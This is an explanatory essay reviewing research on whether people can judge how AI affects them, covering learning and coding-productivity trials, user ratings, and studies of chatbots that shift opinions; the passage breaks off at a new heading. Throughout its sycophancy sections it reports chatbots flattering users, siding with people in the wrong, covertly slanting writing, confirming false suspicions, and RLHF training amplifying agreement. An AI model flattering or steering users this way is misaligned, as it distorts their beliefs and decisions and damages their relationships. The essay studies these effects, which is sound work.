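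People who do badly on a test usually overestimate their score by more than people who do well, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. This effect was weaker among people using ChatGPT. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers an explanation. The quality of an essay written without tools is some evidence of the writer's skill, but a novice using a chatbot can produce work that looks like an expert's. Because the chatbot supplies part of the skill, a good result is much weaker evidence of what the writer could do alone.

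### Practising with a chatbot

Students need to know what they can do alone because they will have to sit exams. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in mathematics lessons with nearly a thousand students. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes four 90-minute sessions at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each session, students had an ordinary lesson, practised on set problems, and then sat a closed-book exam on the same kinds of problem.

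The groups differed only in the practice period. One group used their textbooks and notes, another had "GPT Base", which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had "GPT Tutor", which teachers had set up to give hints instead of solutions. The researchers had also given GPT Tutor the correct answers.

| Group | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Exam score, compared with textbook group | What students believed |
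|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | They had learned as much as the others |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | They had done better than the others |

Both groups of chatbot users were too optimistic, but the group that did better also rated itself higher. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than the textbook group, while students with GPT Base, who did worse than the Tutor group, thought they had done as well as the textbook group. Judgements like these could help a student choose the better of the two chatbots, but a GPT Base user could not learn from them that she would have been better off with her textbook.

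GPT Base students mostly asked for the answer and copied it, though it was correct only about half the time. Current models rarely fail at school mathematics, so students today would copy fewer errors. But they could still skip solving the problem, and reliable answers would give them even less reason to stop and think. Practice that goes smoothly feels like learning even when the learner isn't doing the work. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) places the GPT Base result in a wider pattern in which learners overestimate their understanding after practising with help that they won't have in the test.

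When people use AI over long periods, signs of benefit can appear well before signs of harm. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. Students started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare score changes between those who had started and those who had not. After students started, their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and their homework took 30 per cent less time. Within six months, however, their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 per cent lower. Scores were also 18 per cent lower on the high school entrance exam and 24 per cent lower on the college entrance exam, and the full effect took about two years to appear.

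These students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the estimates assume that users and non-users would otherwise have changed in the same way. Declining motivation, for example, might lead a student both to start using AI and to do worse in exams. But the order of events matches what the Turkish experiment found within a single lesson. A student who judges AI by her homework notices better marks and more free evenings almost immediately.

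### Estimating the time saved

Software developers can be wrong about AI even when they are experts at the work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran the best-known trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic models released by early 2025.

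Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, they took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Experts who were not taking part also predicted savings, of 39 per cent among economists and 38 per cent among machine-learning researchers.

A task that would have taken a developer 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. If she thought AI had cut her time by a fifth, she must have thought the task would have taken 149 minutes by hand. Developers recorded their own working times, so they had good information about Y(1), the time with AI. Their error was probably mostly in Y(0), the time without it.

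Working with AI may also have felt quicker than it was. Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working this way took less effort. If so, a developer who cared more about saving effort than time could reasonably keep using AI, although she would be wrong to think it made her faster.

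The estimate of the slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2 to 39 per cent. Even a 2 per cent slowdown is 22 percentage points away from what the developers believed. In a post on how it communicates its findings, METR (2025) described "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

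That distinction was sensible, because the finding of a slowdown was soon out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a new experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but the real savings were probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20.

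METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the experiment could not measure by how much. A participant in the first trial had noticed the change earlier. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, he accepted that AI might have slowed him down a few months before, but found it much harder to believe that the newer models would. He had also kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial, so its result may understate how much AI helped his work as a whole.

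The 19 per cent slowdown is therefore weak evidence about current coding tools. The gap between belief and measurement is still informative, though nobody knows how large it is today. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller gain in the value of their work, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording. Both answers could be accurate, because a researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may hardly matter to her project.

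There was no experiment to check the survey answers against, but METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. The only study METR knew of that compared workers' estimates with an experiment on the same people and the same measure was its own trial of 16 developers. That trial shows that experts can misjudge even the direction of an effect, but it is too small to support a correction factor for everyone else. A programmer who says in late 2026 that AI saves her time is probably right about the direction.

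### Whether experience and knowledge of AI help

In both of their studies, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants who had used ChatGPT how well they understood AI technically. Those who reported more understanding overestimated their scores by more, with a correlation of about 0.2. In the second study, they were also slightly worse at telling which of their answers were right.

These relationships are small, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences between people. Participants also rated their own understanding of AI, so someone who exaggerates it may exaggerate her test score for the same reason. The result is some evidence that people who feel well informed about AI are not better judges of their work with it, but it does not show that learning about AI makes anyone a worse judge.

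Developers in the METR trial did not improve much with hours of use either. Their estimate of the time AI saved them fell only from 24 to 20 per cent over the study, although AI actually slowed them down. They also did not clearly get faster with Cursor over their first 30 to 50 hours.

Knowing about a specific error may help more. In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR weakly favours the explanation that this made their estimates more accurate. They might instead have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. *Designing Against Deskilling* describes a field experiment in which access to a language model improved consultants' creative work, particularly for those who planned and monitored their own thinking. This suggests that how people use AI may matter more than how much they know about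 it.

The clearest case of expertise is in a different skill, recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to read 300 English articles and say whether a human or an AI had written each one. People who often used language models for writing were very good at this, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong on only one article. They also beat most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when the AI text had been paraphrased to disguise it. They noticed telltale words and subtler features that software finds hard to assess.

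### Why feedback matters

Russell and colleagues gave these readers no special training or feedback, but their ordinary work had probably supplied plenty. Someone who writes with a chatbot every day reads thousands of sentences that she knows came from a machine, alongside others that she knows came from people, which gives her a large set of labelled examples. But recognising that a chatbot wrote a paragraph doesn't tell her whether it is true, and few of the claims she reads are labelled true or false.

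The METR developers show the same contrast within one group. They badly misjudged how AI affected their speed, but they were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. A developer can check her forecast as soon as she finishes a task, but she can't tell whether AI made her faster or slower without a second time to compare, and she has no reason to do the task again.

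Feedback can also come late or leave the cause of a problem unclear. Code that doesn't run reveals a chatbot's mistake within seconds, but a wrong date in an essay may go unnoticed until someone who knows the subject reads it. The Chinese students got exam results every month, but a student could easily blame a lower mark on harder material or a bad day. Drawing on research on AI use, *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) lists a lack of feedback and a poor understanding of what AI cannot do among the causes of shallow self-evaluation.

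More reliable chatbots could make this problem worse. A user whose chatbot gets one answer in three wrong soon learns to check, but if it gets only one in fifty wrong, checking usually finds no error, and she may well have stopped by the time an error matters. She might still be better off overall because she encounters far fewer errors, but she gets less practice at recognising them.

Designers can supply some of the missing feedback. *Designing Against Deskilling* gave learners information about their AI use as they practised, and the learners then left less of the thinking to the AI. Students can also test themselves by closing the chatbot and trying the next problem alone. This shows them what they can do without help, but not what they would have learned from the textbook instead.

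## What users' ratings of a conversation measure

Someone who has asked a chatbot about a quarrel cannot test herself afterwards as a student can, but she can immediately say how the conversation went. Companies and researchers collect these judgments through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, choices between two replies, and short questionnaires.

A rating combines several impressions into one number. The woman whose sister forgot her birthday might give the chatbot five out of five because it was quick and clear, made her feel understood, took her side, or suggested a good way to raise the subject. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which of these reasons she had.

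Some of these impressions are better signs of benefit than others. Ease is convenient, but practice also went smoothly for the Turkish students who used GPT Base, and they did worse in the exam. Feeling understood can be a benefit in itself if she came for comfort. Agreement helps her only if she is right about her sister. Usefulness comes closest to what she needs to know, but she rates the chat before she has tried the advice, so she will probably judge its usefulness by how easy the chat felt and whether the chatbot seemed to understand and agree with her.

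### Taking the user's side

Researchers can test how much agreement matters by changing the chatbot's verdict and keeping most other things the same. Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported two experiments of this kind in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and added a third when they published the work in *Science* (2026). They first checked how often chatbots side with the user, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but 11 leading models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

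In one experiment, 804 Americans imagined they had written one of four such posts, then read a reply that either cleared or blamed them. GPT-4o had produced the favourable replies unprompted, and the researchers then had it rewrite them in the same style with the opposite verdict. They also varied the tone, making some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. Another 801 people did much the same task, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply.

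In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round live chat. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half to a version instructed to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable.

Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how good the replies were. They also rated how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers combined these three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows the differences between participants who used the agreeing chatbot and those who used the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale and as a percentage.

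| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) | 9% higher |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) | About 15% higher |
| Own dispute, live chat | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the agreeing chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. When they wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who got a critical reply from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who got an agreeing one.

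A friendly tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair things, so the verdict itself seems to have influenced them. Participants also rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them, but those replies influenced them no more than replies they attributed to AI. A user's opinion of a reply is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects her.

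Few participants seem to have noticed that the chatbot was biased. Cheng and colleagues found that 7 per cent of people who used the agreeing version described it as objective or neutral in their written comments, as did 8 per cent of those who used the critical one. Each participant used only one version, so nobody could compare its answers with the other's. Some users do spot flattery in daily life. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which examines online discussions, describes people who responded by using the chatbot only for practical tasks. One warned that "out of loneliness, you begin accepting it".

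The difference in ratings is modest. In the live chat it was about 0.46 points, or 9 per cent, which implies that the critical chatbot scored about 5 out of 7. People evidently thought fairly well of a chatbot that told them they had behaved badly. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the difference could come from people liking approval, resenting blame, or both. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

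### Whether apologising less is a harm

Cheng and colleagues treat the lower willingness to repair the relationship as a harm. That is reasonable for the imagined disputes, because Reddit users with no stake in the quarrel had read each story and blamed its author, though they could have been wrong.

The live chat is harder to interpret, because nobody had judged who was in the wrong. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, such as disputes over boundaries in a relationship or over leaving someone out. For example, a man might have refused to lend a friend any more money. The critical chatbot would call his refusal unjustified no matter how often the friend had failed to repay him. If he then felt he should apologise, the critical chatbot would have harmed him, and the agreeing one would have given better advice.

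The live experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can push people towards or away from an apology, but not which group ended up closer to the truth. It also measured only intentions, and some intended apologies never happen. The ratings are also hard to interpret without knowing who was right. If most participants had behaved reasonably, the agreeing chatbot was right more often and partly deserved its higher score. That explanation doesn't apply to the imagined disputes, where participants gave higher ratings to the verdict that the crowd had rejected.

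People also disagree about how often a chatbot should take the user's side. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* from Shaoshuai Meng, who points out that people flatter each other too, and that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right standard depends on whether the user wants an adviser, an editor or a neutral outside opinion. Their comparison with strangers best suits users who want a neutral outside opinion. A woman who wants sympathy about her birthday may be right to rate a chatbot highly for giving it, as long as she doesn't also take it as a judgment of her sister.

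### Four versions of one chatbot

The critical chatbot in the live chat was an extreme case, since it had to find fault with everyone. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a more realistic range. They took GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave it one of three sets of instructions or none:

- The objective version had to judge claims on their merits, push back directly, and hold its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it.
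- The baseline version had no added instructions.
- The soft-sycophantic version had to begin with agreement and raise any concern gently.
- The hard-sycophantic version had to agree even when it had doubts, never contradict the user, and back down whenever the user objected.

They tested all four on standard sets of questions, then with two groups of Americans. In one study, 200 people discussed whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. In the other, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, then revised it after at least two rounds of feedback from the chatbot, which was not allowed to rewrite it. Another AI model graded the drafts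 from 0 to 5 with no information about which version had given the feedback.

| Result | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to exam-style questions, no pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct answers after a user keeps insisting on a wrong one | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions in which people changed their opinion | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
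| Average improvement in emails (points out of 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The top two rows come from different sets of questions, so only comparisons within each row are meaningful. All four versions knew about the same amount, but they differed greatly in whether they stuck to a correct answer under pressure.

The objective version was the best at resisting a mistaken user, but people who discussed policy with it gave it the lowest ratings. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for treating their views respectfully, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26 for the baseline.

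Naveed and Fain's results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because they measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of policy, where there was no correct answer and the objective version's main strength could make little difference. That version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and keep its replies brief, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately and still found that agreement raised ratings, so manner is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

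Neither sycophantic version, however, differed significantly from the baseline on any of the three ratings after adjustment for differences in topic and starting opinions. The hard-sycophantic version scored only 0.03 points above the baseline on respect and 0.12 points below it on satisfaction. The baseline was already agreeable, and its ratings were not far from the top of the scale. Together with Cheng and colleagues' results, this suggests that people rate a chatbot lower when it opposes them but do not keep rating it higher as it agrees more. If so, a company could remove the most extreme flattery without losing approval, but might lose some if it made its chatbot as neutral as the objective version.

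The four versions also had similar effects on what people thought and wrote. People changed their opinion in about 37 per cent of discussions, and this share hardly varied between versions. But people who talked to the objective version moved more towards disagreeing with the policy statement. They also lost confidence in their opinion more often, in 13.9 per cent of discussions compared with 3.6 per cent for the baseline. Whether this loss of confidence is good depends on whether they had been too confident to begin with, which nobody measured.

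In the writing study, people wrote emails complaining about headphones. Those with the objective version, which had the lowest approval in discussions, added more words to their drafts, but their final emails were no better. Differences in quality of up to about 0.2 points are still possible, which is not trivial when the average improvement was 0.3. Still, a user who chose the more pleasant chatbot for this task would have lost little or nothing that the study could detect.

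### How ratings shape the next chatbot

Companies use ratings to train chatbots, so a mistaken rating can affect people other than the user who gave it. If one user scores a reply too high because she is in a good mood and another scores it too low because he is tired, their errors cancel out in the average. But if most users overrate replies that agree with them, the average score for those replies will be too high no matter how many ratings a company collects.

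Companies usually train chatbots on people's ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between two replies to the same message, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences and score any reply. It then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. It may try the new version on a small group of users, release it if they like it, and collect their ratings for the next round of training.

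*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how this process can magnify a small bias. In an invented example, a user is mistaken, the chatbot agrees with her in half of its replies, and raters prefer the agreeing reply in 55 per cent of comparisons. The odds that raters prefer agreement are 55 to 45, or 1.22. In a simple version of the paper's model, training multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by 1.22^β, where β is how strongly the company pushes it towards high scores. The chatbot will then agree 73 per cent of the time if β is 5, and 88 per cent if β is 10. If raters prefer corrections, the same process makes agreement rarer.

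Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, replies that endorsed the error scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. For the rest, the corrections scored at least as high.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that used several new sources of data, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it in advance liked it, and OpenAI released it. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company thinks the ratings probably contributed to this behaviour, along with other changes that had looked harmless individually.

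However, ratings are probably not the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. The models were about as sycophantic before they learned from preferences as they were at the end. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was present once the models had learned to imitate example replies. Companies sometimes take such examples from earlier chatbots, so users' preferences could still have had an indirect influence, which this study did not test.

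The preferences themselves are also less biased toward agreement than the OpenAI case might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right, so agreeing was the correct response.

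### What to ask instead

A rating is good evidence of how a conversation felt to the user, which may be most of what matters if the user only wanted comfort. Low ratings can also reveal failures, such as misunderstanding the question. OpenAI reports that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But ratings are a poor way to compare agreeable chatbots with ones that object, because users may rate a chatbot lower for objecting even when its objection is sound.

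Agreement seems to affect some ratings more than others. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues found that agreement raised people's stated likelihood of using the chatbot again by 13 per cent, but raised their ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous it was by only 8 per cent. In Naveed and Fain's study, the objective version scored 0.78 points below the baseline on respect and 0.52 below it on trust in its information and reasoning. Asking users about reliability may therefore work a little better than asking how the chatbot treated them or whether they would use it again, although neither study set out to compare questions.

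The setting may matter more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked separately at cases where a user made an unjustified moral claim. In Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two replies to their own messages, people favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a project that recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, participants leaned against it by 2.3 points. The two groups saw different conversations, so the wording of the task may explain only part of the difference.

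After a failed update to GPT‑4o, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If a woman asks a chatbot how to talk to her sister and rates the advice a week later, she can take into account how the talk went, though she still won't know how it would have gone without the chatbot.

Researchers could also ask her about the content of the conversation, with questions such as "Did it suggest how your sister might see this?" She could answer by scrolling up, and her answer would depend less on whether she enjoyed the reply. In the live chat, the agreeing chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, and the critical one did so much more often. Participants were about equally likely to call either one objective, so asking whether the chatbot was fair might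 not have distinguished them. Nobody in these studies tried asking about content, and a yes would not prove that the advice was good.

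## Whether users notice that a chatbot is changing their views

Suppose the woman whose sister forgot her birthday first assumed it was an oversight, but after half an hour with a chatbot she believes her sister is selfish. If she then asks herself whether the chatbot misled her, she will compare what it told her with what she now believes about her sister, and the two will match because the chatbot helped to form that belief. People can feel lonely or tired, but they can't feel that a belief they hold is false, because they would then stop holding it. A belief that a chatbot has distorted therefore feels the same as one it has corrected.

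Her confidence is no better a guide. Suppose she is 60 per cent sure she is right to be angry, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A candid friend would agree with her in 80 per cent of cases where she was right and 30 per cent where she was wrong. The friend's agreement should multiply her odds by 80/30, or about 2.7, and make her 80 per cent sure. A chatbot that agrees 90 per cent of the time, whether she is right or wrong, should leave her at 60 per cent. But if she treats it like the friend and counts three agreeing replies as three separate opinions, she will end up 97 per cent sure without learning anything about whether she is right.

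These numbers are invented, but ordinary chatbots do tend to side with the user. On one standard set of questions, Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini took the user's stated side 71.7 per cent of the time with no added instructions, and 54.8 per cent of the time when told to be objective. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out that such exchanges can continue for hours or even days, which gives a user many more than three chances to count the same agreement again.

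### Assistants with a known slant

Researchers can test whether people notice a chatbot's influence by building one with a slant they have chosen. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set the assistant to either favour or criticise social media.

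People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of them said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The researchers then asked people what they thought of the assistant.

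| What participants said | Assistant shared their view | Assistant opposed their view |
|---|---|---|
| Its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| It had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | About 20% |

Most people who said the assistant had not influenced them may have been right about their opinions, even if they were wrong about their posts, since a rise from 35 to 45 per cent could come from one person in ten changing their answer. The question about balance is a fairer test, because every assistant in the table had a slant. Few people noticed the slant when it matched their own views.

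It is also difficult to notice a change by remembering what one used to think. At the end of the study, participants reported what they had believed before it began. These recollections should have been similar across the randomly assigned groups, but they differed according to the assistant people had used, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. A user who compares her present view with her remembered one may therefore see less change than there has been. (The columns in the table depend on the same recollections, so they are approximate too.)

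Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) report a later pair of experiments with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the second, they avoided the problem of memory by recording opinions weeks before the writing task. People then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with suggestions from a slanted version of GPT-4, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The views of those who received suggestions moved from the recorded starting point towards the assistant's position, while the views of those who wrote unaided did not. Across the study, roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly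 shape views on social issues*.

In the first experiment, on standardised testing in schools, the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale. It also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who had not accepted any of the suggested words. Writing with the assistant had a stronger effect than reading the same arguments in a list, possibly because people infer what they think from what they have just written. The experiments did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, the influence would be especially hard to notice, because users would remember making the argument themselves.

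### Seeing disagreement as bias

People seem to judge a chatbot's slant by its distance from their own opinion. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found this in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Some participants discussed a political issue such as gun control or abortion with a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, others talked with one that questioned it, and a control group chatted about dogs and cats (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

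The affirming chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning one made them less so. But people saw the affirming chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased. They also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to the affirming one.

The third experiment separated an agreeable chatbot's one-sided facts from its validation. Some versions gave facts on one side of the issue, and others only validated or disagreed with the user. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. A user who has learned to ignore compliments might therefore still be persuaded by one-sided facts. These could all be true, and she would have to know the subject fairly well to notice what the chatbot had left out.

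When asked, people can tell that a chatbot is agreeing with them. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as much more sycophantic than restrained ones (d = 2.32, a very large effect), and the difference was nearly as large for uncritical agreement alone (d = 2.17). But Cheng and colleagues' live chats suggest that people may notice the agreement without seeing it as bias, because a chatbot that shares their opinion seems right to them.

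Users find it harder to notice changes in the chatbot's own position. In the experiment reported in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), two thirds of the 266 participants debated controversial topics with GPT-4o, which began by arguing against them. The chatbot's position moved by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, or by 1.5 if it had information about the participant, while the participants' positions moved by about 0.9. Participants sensed that the two positions had moved closer, but by much less than the researchers measured. They also rated the two versions of the chatbot as equally sycophantic, although the one with information about them shifted more. Someone who wins an argument with a chatbot may take this as a sign that her argument was good.

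### Changes for the better

A chatbot can also change a user's views for the better. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to forecast the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided with no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

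The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and became slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the replies contained enough neglected considerations to outweigh this bias. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further towards their initial leanings. The more sycophantic version weakened the benefit but still did not make choices more extreme than they were without a chatbot.

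People may be more willing to change their minds about a portfolio than about something more personal, such as whether they behaved badly in a quarrel with a sister. Still, most of the harmful effects in this literature come from chatbots that researchers had told to flatter or take a side. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje's team found no effect on political attitudes from standard models without such instructions.

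Users of the ordinary chatbot also became more confident that they had chosen well. On questions with a right answer, their confidence rose by 0.14 standard deviations and their accuracy by 0.12. People in the political experiments also became more certain, after hearing only one side. A user therefore can't tell from feeling surer whether a conversation made her more accurate or gave her only one side. However, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong with it.

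### Real conversations and their ratings

Experiments last minutes and use topics researchers choose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for distorted views in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, Claude models read and classified the conversations. More than 95 per cent of their severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

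The researchers call a conversation disempowering if it leads users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not truly theirs, or act against their values. They mostly measured the potential for this, because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or did next. They called a case "actualised" when they found signs that a distortion had occurred.

The ratings come from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The baseline is the share of thumbs-up ratings across the whole sample.

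| Kind of distortion | What it can look like | Actualised cases in the one-week sample | Thumbs-up rate for actualised cases in the rated sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms that relatives or agencies are spying on the user | 0.048% | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and the user adopts the verdict | None found | Well below baseline |
| Action | Claude scripts a message to an ex-partner and the user sends it | 0.018% | Well below baseline |

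Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

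Claude most often validated something the user already suspected, and the user then built on its answer. It rarely invented the false beliefs. In a group of about 50 cases where people had acted on their false beliefs, they had sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Some had lost money or faced legal trouble, but most still held the belief. People who had sent messages that Claude drafted were quicker to see a problem, and made comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

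Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Together with the last column of the table, this is some evidence that users enjoy being misled, fail to notice a false belief, and object only when they regret something they have done, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The first two claims are plausible.

The low ratings partly result from how the researchers found the cases. They acknowledge that they identified distorted actions and value judgements largely by expressions of regret. Someone who has just typed "you made me do stupid things" will probably press thumbs-down, so the low rating adds little information beyond the regret itself.

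The high ratings of conversations in which users adopted false beliefs have a similar problem, which Sharma and colleagues do not discuss. One sign of adopting a belief was a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", and users who write that are likely to be pleased with the conversation. Users who became suspicious and argued with Claude were less likely to be counted, so the group leaves out many of the people who noticed.

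Even the potential for distortion depends partly on how users behave. One criterion for a severe value-judgement case is that the user relies on Claude for moral guidance, and people who trust Claude that much will tend to rate it highly. Such trust is less likely to explain the higher ratings for reality distortion, which is defined mainly by what Claude does, such as endorsing a questionable belief. Those ratings are therefore the best evidence here that users don't usually object to such endorsement at the time.

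That evidence has limits too. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user might have pressed thumbs-up because Claude wrote her a useful letter before it confirmed her suspicions. Nobody knows how she would have rated a more sceptical reply. The classifier also saw only the transcript, and the most common targets of reality distortion were other people's thoughts and feelings. A model that reads one side of a story cannot always tell whether a husband is lying, so some users it classified as deceived may have been right.

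The table also gives a rating for actualised value-judgement distortion, although the researchers found none in one week of ordinary traffic. The rated conversations come from a different sample, which covers a year and, as the researchers note, may contain more than the usual share of problems. Still, a type of case that did not appear once in 1.5 million conversations is unlikely to be common in a sample a third of that size, so its rating is probably based on very few conversations.

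### Warning users in advance

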